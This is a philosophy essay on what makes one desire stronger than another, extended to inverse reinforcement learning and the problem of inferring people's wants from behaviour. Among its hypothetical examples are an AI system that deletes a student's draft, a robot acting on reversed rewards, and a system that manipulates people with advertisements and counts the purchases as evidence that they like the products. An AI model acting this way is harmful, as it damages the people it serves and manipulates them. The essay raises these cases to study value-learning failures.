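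Burdman thinks his view revises the ordinary concept only mildly, since people already recognise all five dimensions and would have to give up only the assumption that strength is fundamentally one thing. He acknowledges in his notes that he knows of no experiments on whether people do assume this. He answers the complaint that pluralism leaves us without a clear concept of strength by saying that desires may have many dimensions, in which case a clearer concept would be less accurate.

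### When someone has to choose

That reply is fair, but it doesn't tell us which of two desires is stronger. Burdman asks what property we refer to when we call a desire strong, and he sets aside questions about comparing desires. His pluralism still affects how we can compare them. He wants to go to the next Juana Molina concert much more than he wants soup for lunch, and if the desire for the concert is stronger on every dimension, there is nothing to dispute. When the dimensions conflict, he says we can choose among them only on pragmatic grounds, which presumably depend on why we are asking.

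It often works to choose the measure of a desire's strength that suits the purpose, and people with different purposes can use "strong" differently without disagreeing. Someone who wants to predict whether the woman making breakfast will go back to bed should consider motivational force. A doctor helping a patient stay off a drug for a year needs to know how often the desire will recur and how long it will last, because even moderate cravings can cause a relapse if there are enough of them.

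Pluralism works less well for someone who is trying to decide. Suppose a woman has a year's leave and can either finish a degree or go sailing. She has wanted the degree for ten years, through several setbacks, and would probably choose it if she had to decide today, but she feels little about it. She started wanting to sail last month, and now she daydreams about it every afternoon with great longing. She thinks the two would be equally good. If she asks which she wants more, a pluralist can tell her that the degree is ahead in force and persistence, and sailing in feeling and recurrence, but she probably already knows that.

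A holistic theory of desire might get a single answer by averaging the dimensions, but the answer would depend on how they are weighted. Suppose we score each desire from 0 to 10 for feeling, force, persistence and recurrence. The degree gets 2, 7, 9 and 3, and sailing gets 9, 4, 1 and 8. If all four count equally, sailing comes out stronger, by 5.5 to 5.25. If force counts double, the degree does, by 5.6 to 5.2. We would need a reason to prefer one set of weights, and a way to decide how much daily longing equals ten years of persistence.

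Her reasons for asking may help her choose the weights. If she is worried about losing interest halfway through the year, she should give more weight to persistence. If she is afraid of spending the year on something that no longer excites her, she should give more weight to feeling. Pluralism is useful here because it replaces one obscure question with several that she can answer. But she may have no such worry and just want to do whichever she wants more. Burdman's pragmatic grounds then don't help her, because they select a dimension according to her purpose, and her only purpose is to find out which desire is stronger. A pluralist who won't choose the weights arbitrarily has to say that neither desire is stronger overall.

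## When there is no fact about which desire is strongest

If the woman choosing between her degree and a year's sailing can't tell which she wants more, she may not have overlooked anything about herself. Baker argues that in many comparisons like hers, neither desire is stronger until the person forms a view about which one is, and that forming this view can then help make it true.

### Why many comparisons have no answer

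Baker thinks motivational force and felt intensity both count towards a desire's strength, as his comparison of the two office workers suggests. But he has no clear intuition about whether the lazy worker wants a clean office more than she wants coffee. We would need a common scale to add the two together, and he thinks there isn't one.

Lacking a clear intuition about which desire is stronger is weak evidence that there is no fact about it. One crowd may be larger than another even if I have no idea which. But counting would settle which crowd is larger, whereas we could know exactly how forceful and how intense each of the lazy worker's desires is and still not know how to combine the figures. This makes Baker's conclusion more plausible.

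Baker argues that many comparisons would still have no answer even if we measured strength by force alone or by feeling alone. Force changes with time and surroundings. A person may be strongly disposed to say something unkind for a moment or two, and then strongly disposed not to. Feelings vary too, and those of different kinds often have no exact ranking. Baker also mentions a smoker who craves cigarettes and is more motivated to smoke than to quit, but who may value her health more than smoking. He doesn't say whether valuing something adds to how much a person wants it. If it does, we would have to combine it with force and feeling.

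The changes in force and feeling are a smaller problem than the missing scale. A town's temperature changes every hour, but it still has an average for the year. Changes leave the ranking of two desires unsettled only if the ranking depends on which reasonable period or circumstances we choose. That is unlikely with the unkind remark, since the urge is gone in a minute, but quite likely with a desire that comes and goes over several years.

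Baker thinks a few comparisons between desires could lack an answer without mattering much to a theory of desire. But he thinks such cases are almost bound to occur in major choices, such as which career to pursue or whether to have children. The feelings on each side are of different kinds, the person's inclinations waver, and she knows her enthusiasm for carrying out either decision will rise and fall. He finds this hard to accept, because people begin these choices by asking what they want, and it would be strange if that question had no answer in the situations that most often prompt it.

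I don't think it would be so strange if there were no fact about which desire is stronger. We mostly ask what we want when it isn't obvious, and one reason it may not be obvious is that neither desire is stronger. But Baker still has to explain how people reach answers about careers and children, and why they often act on those answers for years.

### How a judgement can make itself true

Baker calls some judgements "verdictive", a term he takes from J. L. Austin. For example, a referee who rules that a team has scored both reports a goal and gives the team the point. Baker's main comparison is with judges, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described them.

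Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park. It plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to skateboards or pushchairs. Hart held that the law is sometimes indeterminate in such cases, and that a judge's ruling then helps to determine what it requires. If a judge rules that skateboards are vehicles, the police start stopping skateboarders, lawyers warn their clients, and other judges cite the ruling. In Hart's view, facts about the law are facts about what officials enforce and what people accept as authoritative, so the law now bans skateboards. The judge may have meant only to report what the law already required, but the ruling changes the law because people believe it and act on it.

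Baker thinks something similar can happen within one person. Suppose the woman considers her feelings and her past efforts and comes to believe that she wants to sail more than she wants to finish her degree. She plans on that basis, booking a place on a boat and putting off her thesis when the two conflict. If she wavers, it makes sense to her to use her willpower in favour of sailing. She is soon disposed to choose sailing in a wide range of situations. Since a desire's strength consists partly in such dispositions, her belief is then true partly because she holds it.

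Baker argues that her belief about herself has these effects because, in judging that she wants to sail more, she implicitly judges that it would be rational for her to have the motives that such a desire would support. Following Michael Smith, he adds that rational people tend to acquire the attitudes they think it would be rational to have. In the ideal case, the belief is part of what makes the desire stronger. In a less rational person, the belief may be false at first and gradually cause the changes that make it true.

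The same can happen with a desire for something as a means. Someone deciding whether to spend fifteen dollars on a CD can't work out everything the money might do for her over the next twenty years. If she judges roughly how much she wants money in general, she can make this choice and many others more easily. Baker admits that she may then want money more or less than her desires for the things it could buy would justify.

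### How much a judgement can settle

Baker thinks people can be wrong about their strongest desires. If the woman clearly wants the degree more, her belief that she wants to sail more is false, at least to begin with. Her belief may also fail to change her dispositions, or it may change them and she may still not act on it on a particular day, in which case she is weak-willed. Even a successful judgement will probably leave some indeterminacy, since there will be circumstances in which she would act against it, and her feelings may not change. Baker claimed in an earlier abstract that simply asking the question often resolves the indeterminacy, but in the published paper Baker claims only that the answer often reduces it.

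The weaker claim is wiser, because a change in force may not be enough. Take the earlier scores for force and feeling, which were 7 and 2 for the degree and 4 and 9 for sailing, and suppose that we can reasonably count the two equally, or count force up to three times as much as feeling. The weighted averages are:

| | Force and feeling count equally | Force counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
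| Before she judges | Degree 4.5, sailing 6.5 | Degree 5.75, sailing 5.25 |
| She judges for sailing, and its force rises from 4 to 5 | Degree 4.5, sailing 7 | Degree 5.75, sailing 6 |
| She judges for the degree, and its force rises from 7 to 10 | Degree 6, sailing 6.5 | Degree 8, sailing 5.25 |

Before she judges, neither desire is stronger on every reasonable weighting. If she judges in favour of sailing, a small increase in its force puts it ahead on all of them. But if she judges in favour of the degree, even a force of 10 out of 10 doesn't put the degree ahead on all of them, because she still feels so little about it.

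Baker says it is often enough that the judgement leads her to choose one option systematically in a wide range of situations. Either judgement could succeed by that standard, but the standard measures only motivational force, and he began by arguing that feeling counts too. In a note, he makes the more promising suggestion that interpreting her feelings may change them, or change how much they count. Deciding how much they count would be much like a judge choosing between reasonable readings of a law. It is less clear how a belief about which desire is stronger could decide this if she isn't thinking about how much her feelings count at all.

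### Discovering a desire

Sometimes people do find out what they want. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) imagines Katherine, who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Over the following weeks she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries telling herself that she wants another child, to see whether she resists the idea. Then she notices that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and concludes that what she really wants is to have him over again.

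If Katherine had decided a week earlier that she wanted a second child, she could have planned for one, but she would apparently have been wrong about what she wanted. Lawlor adds that being able to live with an answer does not guarantee that it is right. Some people cling to their first answer because not knowing distresses them.

Baker welcomes Lawlor's view that we infer our desires from such feelings and images. He can say that Katherine already wanted to have her son's infancy back and could discover this. But she might not be able to tell whether she had discovered a preference or created it by judging that she had it. Lawlor says that when someone has identified her desire, the nagging question typically stops and she begins to feel hope and make plans. We would expect much the same if her judgement had created the preference. Baker accepts that it feels like discovery, and argues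 mainly from common assumptions about how desires guide and justify action. That is a fair way to argue, but it leaves us without a good way to tell how often people create their preferences.

### Looking at what is worth wanting

Some philosophers think we learn about our own minds by looking outward. If someone asks whether you believe there will be another world war, you consider the state of the world instead of searching your mind for a belief. Richard Moran extends this idea to desire. On his view, someone who wonders whether she wants something should ask whether it is worth wanting. Webber (2016) objects that this method can work only if she already has some other way of knowing what she wants.

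In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne imagines a friend asking whether he wants to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He answers by thinking about the food, the décor and the journey. His proposed rule is that if an option is desirable, in the sense of pleasant or excellent, you should believe you want it. He chooses "desirable" over "best" because he may also want to go to the sushi bar when the Indian restaurant is slightly better. And if he dislikes both kinds of food and his companion is a bore, the Indian restaurant may be the better option without his wanting to go.

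Baker has to reject this as a general account, because the people he describes answer the question by considering their own feelings and motives. He objects that people recognise many careers and much music as valuable without wanting to pursue the careers or listen to the music. He also objects that someone can know which option she wants most without thinking that any of them is best.

Byrne anticipates a case like those in the first objection. Lying miserably on his sofa, he knows that a bike ride would be enjoyable and do him good, but he also knows that he doesn't want to go. He explains this knowledge by his intention to stay on the sofa, which he thinks is neither desirable nor better than cycling. If he wanted to cycle, it would be hard to explain why he stays. This works for the sofa but not for careers. A contented teacher may think that medicine is a desirable career, but she can't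 infer from her intention to keep teaching that she doesn't want to be a doctor, because teaching is desirable too. Byrne could say that medicine isn't desirable for her, but she might need to know something about her own tastes to work that out. His explanation also assumes that people know their intentions, and Baker argues in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that Byrne's account of how they know them is less simple than it looks.

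Baker's other objection is less effective against Byrne, who distinguishes in a note between wanting something and preferring it to every other option, and says he is discussing only wanting. But this restriction means his rule doesn't help the woman with a year's leave, who thinks that sailing and finishing her degree are both desirable, and equally good. She can use the rule to conclude that she wants both, but she already knows that.

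Ashwell (2013) argues that no existing outward-looking account of how we know our desires succeeds, though a better one may be possible. Baker needs only the more modest claim here that what is worth wanting often doesn't determine what someone wants most, which seems right.

### Velleman's self-fulfilling predictions

David Velleman also thinks that people's beliefs about themselves can make themselves true, but he has predictions in mind. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, quotes Velleman's definition of intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment". The requirement of a desire excludes an insomniac whose belief that he won't sleep keeps him awake, since he doesn't intend to stay awake. According to Baker, Velleman first explained these predictions by a desire to understand oneself, and later by a drive to know the truth, which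 operates below the level of the person's own aims. People satisfy either one by doing what they expect to do.

The two theories differ when someone expects to act against her strongest desire. Suppose the woman believes she most wants to finish her degree, but predicts that she will give it up, as she has given up other things. Velleman's theory implies that her prediction should give her some motivation to quit, while Baker's implies that her belief about what she wants should give her some motivation to carry on. Both effects seem possible, since low expectations sometimes discourage people. But we wouldn't say that predicting failure had made her want to quit more than she wants the degree, so Baker has good reason not to treat her judgement about what she most wants as a prediction.

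Baker also says that his theory needs weaker assumptions. It doesn't assume that intentions are beliefs or that everyone has a drive for self-understanding. Avoiding the first assumption is an advantage because people can intend to do things they aren't sure they will do. But the theory does assume that people generally tend towards rational coherence, which is also a substantial claim, even if many philosophers already accept it.

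### Believing without evidence

Rae Langton raised a further objection to Velleman, which Holton illustrates with a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Holton asks whether you can form a belief about the card's colour, and whether you would be right to. Baker sees that the objection may apply to him too, because once the woman learns that neither desire is stronger, she seems to have no evidence for either answer.

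Baker can't rely on the reply that she can't go wrong because whichever answer she believes will become true. He accepts that a judgement about one's strongest desire may fail to make itself true. Holton's *Free Will XV* identifies the idea in this reply as the one behind what Velleman calls "epistemic freedom": someone may be able to affirm any of several incompatible propositions and be right. Antill reports that philosophers have recently used self-fulfilling beliefs to argue against the view that we neither can nor ought to believe things at will.

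He says instead that she can believe irrationally, and that this may be useful. Someone jumping a gorge may do better if he is confident of reaching the other side, even if he has no good reason to be. Baker thinks Velleman can't give this answer, because on Velleman's theory a reason to do something is a reason to believe that one will do it. Baker also points out that the problem will be rare, because few people have heard that the strengths of their desires may be indeterminate, and fewer still have compelling evidence that this is so in the choice they are facing.

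The point about rarity is convincing, because most people who ask what they want have mixed evidence, and it is easy to imagine them reading a little too much into it and reaching an answer. The advice to believe irrationally is much less useful to anyone who needs it. If the woman is convinced that neither desire is stronger, she can't easily come to believe otherwise just because it would help her. She would do better to decide what to do, which doesn't require evidence that either desire is stronger.

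### Committing oneself instead

Some philosophers think people generally settle such questions by making decisions of this kind. According to Baker, Harry Frankfurt held that a person can decisively identify with one of her desires, and Ruth Chang holds that a person can create new reasons by an act of will when her existing ones don't settle a choice. Neither was explaining what makes one desire stronger than another, but Baker thinks we could adapt their theories to do so. If the woman committed herself to sailing, she would acquire the same plans and dispositions as if she had come to believe she wanted it more, but she wouldn't need evidence to make the commitment.

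Baker allows that people may have these powers but denies that they usually use them to determine their desires. Wanting generally seems to happen to us. People realise that they have fallen in love, and when they ask themselves what they want, they often feel that they recognise the answer. A belief fits this experience better than a commitment does, because we don't choose our beliefs. Baker exempts Frankfurt's later work, which treats caring about something as a state people can't help being in.

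Baker himself says experience misleads us here, since we seem to discover preferences that our judgements partly create. One could object that if we can miss the effect of our judgements, we might also miss having made a commitment. But a decision is harder to overlook than the effects of a belief, so his argument still has some weight. It is more convincing when someone says she realised she wanted children than when she says she couldn't tell and in the end just decided to have them.

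A commitment may also leave open which desire is stronger. If the woman decides to sail because the boat leaves on Friday, she knows what she will do, but she may wonder for months whether she wanted the degree more.

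## Inferring wants from behaviour

If the woman sails on Friday, a friend who knows only that she went may conclude that she wanted to sail more than she wanted her degree, although she isn't sure of this herself. People often draw such conclusions about each other, and researchers have written algorithms that do something similar. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives numerical scores to outcomes or actions, and a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of someone's choices and works out a reward function that represents what the person wants.

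Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one motive was practical. It is hard to write down a good reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but people can show a robot how they do it. Economists had begun estimating preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, mostly to predict how people would respond to new policies, and the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

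A driver's route is probably a fairly good guide to the route she wants. Behaviour is a worse guide to what the lazy worker or the woman with her phone wants. An algorithm that has only their behaviour as data needs some assumption about how that behaviour relates to what they want.

### From choices to scores

People don't make the same choice every time, so researchers need a choice model, a rule linking what a person wants to the probability of each choice. The usual one makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β measures how reliably the person picks options with higher rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the highest reward. For two options, A and B, the rule gives

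ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = β × (reward of A − reward of B)

Suppose the lazy worker has half an hour free every afternoon and spends it either going out for coffee or cleaning her office. She goes for coffee nine times in ten. If β is 1, coffee scores higher than a clean office by ln 9, or about 2.2.

We can infer from her choices only the difference between the two scores, not how high either one is. Even the size of that difference depends on the value we assumed for β. If β were 2, the same choices would put coffee only 1.1 ahead. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, likewise notes that we can rescale the rewards without changing the predictions, as long as we rescale the noise to match.

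The model so far has no term for effort, and it treats any error as random. Anything that makes the worker choose coffee more often therefore raises coffee's score, whether that is love of coffee, hatred of cleaning or habit. The scores roughly measure the motivational force of her desires to do each thing, rather than of her desires for coffee and for a clean office.

Rawat and Rust point out that a reward function always fits perfectly if it sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With β at 1, coffee scores ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and cleaning scores ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The difference is again 2.2, but these scores only restate how often she did each thing. Reid's complaint about measuring a motive's strength by whether it prevails applies to them too.

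The choice model also leaves open why she cleans on one afternoon in ten. Economists usually assume something like the law of desire, that people always choose what is best for them at the time. They also assume that the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. On this reading, cleaning was what she most wanted to do that afternoon, perhaps because a visitor was coming. Others treat the less common choice as a mistake. The formula for the probabilities can be the same either way, so a good fit doesn't show whether she did what she most wanted that day.

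### Adding the cost of effort

We can separate the outcome from the work by letting the reward of an action be the value of its outcome minus the cost of the effort. Suppose cleaning costs the worker 5 units more effort than going out for coffee. Then

(value of coffee − value of a clean office) + 5 = 2.2

so she values a clean office 2.8 more than coffee. If the extra effort cost 2.2 units, she would value them equally, and if it cost nothing, she would value coffee 2.2 more. All three descriptions predict that she will go for coffee nine times in ten, so her choices on these afternoons can't tell us which is right.

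If we only want to predict what she will do next week, either description will do. The difference matters to someone designing a robot that can do one errand for her each day. The robot should bring her coffee if she values coffee more, and clean her office if she hates cleaning but values a clean office more. The robot's help removes the effort that may explain her choices, so a designer who ignored effort would have it fetch coffee every day, even if she would rather have a clean office.

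A similar problem arises when someone wants a thing only as a means. Suppose a woman takes the 9.15 train to the coast most Saturdays. We could assign a high reward to being by the sea or to boarding the 9.15, and either would fit her behaviour. If the railway company reroutes the 9.15 inland and she knows it, the first reward function implies that she will look for another way to the coast, while the second implies that she will board the train as usual. An algorithm that learned the second would wrongly treat an instrumental desire as an intrinsic one.

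Watching her after the timetable changes would help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments that work differently enough can identify her rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one option. Researchers studying readers of serialised fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit every past choice perfectly and still give false predictions about new situations. The proof about two environments also assumes that the choice model is right.

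### Wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer if we didn't take the choice model for granted. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

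Their first result is that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is very short. Whatever the person does, we can suppose that her planner would have produced the same behaviour no matter what she wanted. Here are four explanations of the lazy worker's behaviour:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A clean office more than coffee, but also to avoid cleaning | Fairly sensibly |
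| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To do anything except what she does | She always does what she least wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the strange ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits her behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that does only that. The last three explanations need such a program and hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. The first explanation also has to specify how much she dislikes cleaning and which of her actions are mistakes, which probably makes it longer.

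We also can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse all her wants, and suppose that her planner works against them. The new explanation fits her behaviour equally well and is about equally simple. A robot that acted on it would try to give her what she least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's results assume that a planner can be of any kind, and that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. The result about simplicity also requires a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, since one could invent a language that gives the sensible explanation a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their reasons are that people's judgements about rationality vary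 between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive such judgements from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions include ideas about what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly apt, since what someone wants seems to be a fact about her, but it fits the question of which actions to call mistakes. Two people may agree about everything the woman with her phone would do and still disagree about whether she wants to scroll or scrolls by mistake.

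Looking inside the person might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player has a very good hand, but her opponent has been betting as if his were better. She stays in, perhaps because she wants the money and judges from her cards that she will probably win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could see that she had worked out the odds from her cards and ignored his manner, we would have good evidence that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards. Neuroscientists who measure wanting and liking separately take a similar approach, though an observer would still have to decide which of the two to count as what the person wants.

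Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, reply by restricting the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, so we can't invent a new kind of irrationality for each one. This doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they add one of two assumptions. Either the person is fairly good at getting what she wants, or we already know what she wants in some cases and can learn from those how she plans. Both assumptions are reasonable for most people most of the time. The first is least reliable for people who regularly act against their own wants, who are also the people for whom we most need a theory of mistakes.

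### Models of biased people

Before Armstrong and Mindermann published their result, other researchers had started to build specific errors into the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, as the singer did before her party, and who may also have false beliefs.

Their examples involve a simulated character choosing where to eat in a small town. He wants to go to a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. If he is "naive", he doesn't foresee the temptation, so he takes the shortest route and ends up eating doughnuts. If he is "sophisticated", he foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take the longer route to the café.

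The researchers start with many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and give more weight to those that make the observed actions more probable. In one test, the character ate doughnuts on two occasions and took the longer route to the café on the third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting implied that he preferred doughnuts, and could explain the café visit only as noise.

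When the researchers showed the same three journeys to 50 people, 54% thought he preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so we can't be confident that most people would agree. Still, if people just counted choices, we would expect far more than 46% to say that he preferred doughnuts. This supports the claim that people allow for temptation when they judge what others want, but it doesn't show that they judge correctly. Evans and colleagues say future work should look for a standard other than human judgement.

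Their model defines the character's wants by how he would rank the restaurants if he could have each meal immediately. That seems right for the singer, but less clearly right for Holton's man who resolves to go without water. An algorithm that always treated an early plan as a want and a later change of mind as temptation would conclude that he didn't really want a drink when he got thirsty. Even if we correctly estimate how much a person discounts delayed rewards, we still need another way to decide when to disregard their later wishes.

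A person's choices may also contain too little information to show what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who discount hyperbolically or in other ways that can make their preferences reverse. They show that, in general, inverse reinforcement learning can't recover enough about such a person's rewards to identify what it would be best for her to do. This is consistent with the café result, because Evans and colleagues considered only a few restaurants and assumed in advance how probable different tastes were. But it suggests that adding a discount rate to the choice model won't be enough in general.

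Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated how long it would take. An algorithm that could explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing all night. An AI system acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

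Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's biases from data. They used simulated characters, some of them impatient, overconfident or short-sighted, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. Sometimes this gave better estimates of what a character wanted than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when the researchers supplied what the characters wanted in some of the tasks. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about bias. A more accurate network than the one in these 2019 experiments might do better, but it would still need the assumptions that exclude the reversed explanation.

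*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrationality can make wants easier to infer. Suppose a student has almost no chance of a fellowship. If she knows this, she won't apply, however much she wants it. If she is wildly optimistic, whether she applies will depend on whether she wants it, so we learn more from her choice. But we have to know that she is optimistic, or we will overestimate how much she wants it.

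More recent work relaxes some earlier assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate people's biases from their behaviour, using a model of what they pay attention to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of bias assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and considers people who are still learning. If someone new to a town eats at a bad restaurant several times because she hasn't found the good one, her later choices are better evidence of her tastes than her earlier ones.

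Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't work out the best thing to do. Many of the newest methods don't need to model how the world works, but they still assume that people's beliefs about it are accurate. In one success that Rawat and Rust report, researchers studying professional tennis players took the opposite approach. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred that the servers had mistaken beliefs about which serves would help. That assumption is safe in professional tennis, but we rarely know in advance what someone wants from a free evening.

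*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that a method can produce a definite reward function even when its model of behaviour is wrong. That function may not be the person's own, so we can't tell from a definite answer whether the algorithm has found what she wants or only rewards that would explain her behaviour if she planned as the model assumes.

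### People who stay longer than they want to

Online platforms have much more evidence about what people do than about what they get out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to benefit its users but observes only their engagement, such as how long they stay. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment can differ from what they want.

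This can mislead the platform. Suppose the first video a woman watches does her 10 units of good, because it relaxes her after work. After each video, there is some chance she watches another on impulse, and each further video does her 1 unit of harm through lost sleep. She can't stop herself once she has started, but she can decide whether to keep the app, and she will delete it if her visits do her more harm than good.

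| Chance of watching another | Average videos per visit | Average benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, she watches more and benefits less. If the platform treats the time she spends as a measure of what she wants, everything will seem to be improving until she deletes the app. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and changes that steadily increase engagement can suddenly make people quit.

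Kleinberg and colleagues allow that more engagement can be good for the user. If the videos became more enjoyable, the woman might also watch more of them and be better off. Whether engagement and benefit rise together depends on how the content changes, so the platform can't tell from longer visits alone whether she is benefiting.

Deleting the app is also behaviour, and if she did it calmly after thinking about the past month, it is better evidence of what she wants than her late-night viewing. A platform that took it into account would be less likely to misjudge her. But to give it more weight than her viewing, the platform would have to assume that she is less impulsive when she deletes the app than when she watches. The example stipulates this, and it is plausible for most people, but someone might also delete an app in anger and miss it the next day.

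### Varying effort, delay and cues

Even if behaviour can't settle every question about what someone wants, we learn the most from it when one factor that might explain their choices changes and the others stay the same.

For the lazy worker, we could vary the effort. A colleague might do most of the cleaning, so that finishing it costs her only 2 more units of effort than going for coffee instead of 5. Or we could give her the two buttons described earlier, one for a clean office and one for a coffee. If she values a clean office 2.8 more than coffee, the choice model predicts that she will change her mind:

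| Extra effort of cleaning | Chooses the office, if effort explains her behaviour | Chooses the office, if she just prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 10% | 10% |
| 2 units | 69% | 10% |
| None | 94% | 10% |

If she chose the office 94% of the time with the buttons, it would be very hard to argue that she had wanted coffee more all along. Someone could still say that she only wants a clean office when she doesn't have to clean it. That is a strange way to describe a desire, but it fits everything she does, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. The experiment also assumes that the help changes nothing else, but she might just enjoy cleaning with a colleague.

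The buttons also measure only motivational force, so a worker who always pressed the button for a clean office might still enjoy the coffee more.

If we saw the singer choose between parties and auditions after many different delays, we could estimate how steeply she discounts and how much she would value each if it were immediate. We could then predict when her preference would reverse. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and their discount rates. We would still have to decide whether the singer's choice on Thursday was a mistake or a change in what she wanted.

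An observer can also interfere with what happens after a choice. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who learns which of several options is best by trying them, but doesn't perceive the results accurately. The observer sees only what the person chooses. Suppose a restaurant serves a woman a good meal 40% of the time, and she mistakes half of the bad meals for good ones. She will think her meal was good 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If she misperceives every restaurant in this way, she will choose exactly like an accurate person in a town with better restaurants, provided both start with the same expectations and learn in the same way. By only watching her choices, however long we do it, we can do no better than guess which kind of person she is.

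Biechy and colleagues show that interference can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Suppose someone is confident that a restaurant is good, and we arrange for it to serve her only bad meals for a while. If she is unbiased, she will eventually stop going, but if she has confirmation bias, she will explain the bad meals away and keep going back. For any error rate we accept, some finite number of bad meals is enough to distinguish the two cases.

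The test can fail for other biases. Suppose someone recognises every bad meal but fails to notice some of the good ones. A run of bad meals looks the same to her as it does to an accurate person, so both react the same way. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether we could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Their proofs also assume a particular way of learning, which real diners may not follow. And an AI system that used this test would have to make things go badly for people to find out what they want, and they would have good reason to resent that.

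Cues are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the woman who compulsively checks her email checks it fifty times a day when her phone buzzes and three times when it is silent. The buzzing then causes most of the checking. We could say that each buzz makes her want to read her email, just as the smell of bread makes people want to eat. Or we could say that she wants to read it about three times a day, and that the buzzing makes her look when she doesn't want to. A choice model can include the buzz's effect in the reward or in the error, and the two versions will predict the same behaviour at every volume of the buzz.

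This is a practical problem for a system that can produce cues itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one that shows people manipulative advertisements, then counts their purchases as evidence that they really like the products. Comparing what people buy with and without the advertisements would show how much difference they made. But an advertisement can also tell someone about a record she goes on to love, so buying it only after seeing the advertisement doesn't show that she was manipulated. Knowing whether she still plays it a month later would help, though she might play it out of habit.

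## Inferring wants from reports, and combining the two

The simplest way to find out whether the lazy worker would rather have a clean office or a coffee is to ask her. She knows things about herself that nobody could learn by watching her, such as how she feels when she looks at her desk. But if she says she wants a clean office more, we still have to work out what she means.

She may be describing a feeling. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, discusses a sense of "want" connected with the prospect of pleasure. His example is a starving person who finds everything on a menu tempting, sets aside price and nutrition, and takes a closer look to find out what he wants. She may instead be predicting what she will do, as when someone says "I'll want a coffee by three", meaning she expects to go out for one. She may be judging that a clean office matters more. Or she may be making a decision.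 A customer who tells a waiter that he wants the soup is ordering it, and it would be odd for the waiter to reply that the customer seemed keener on the fish.

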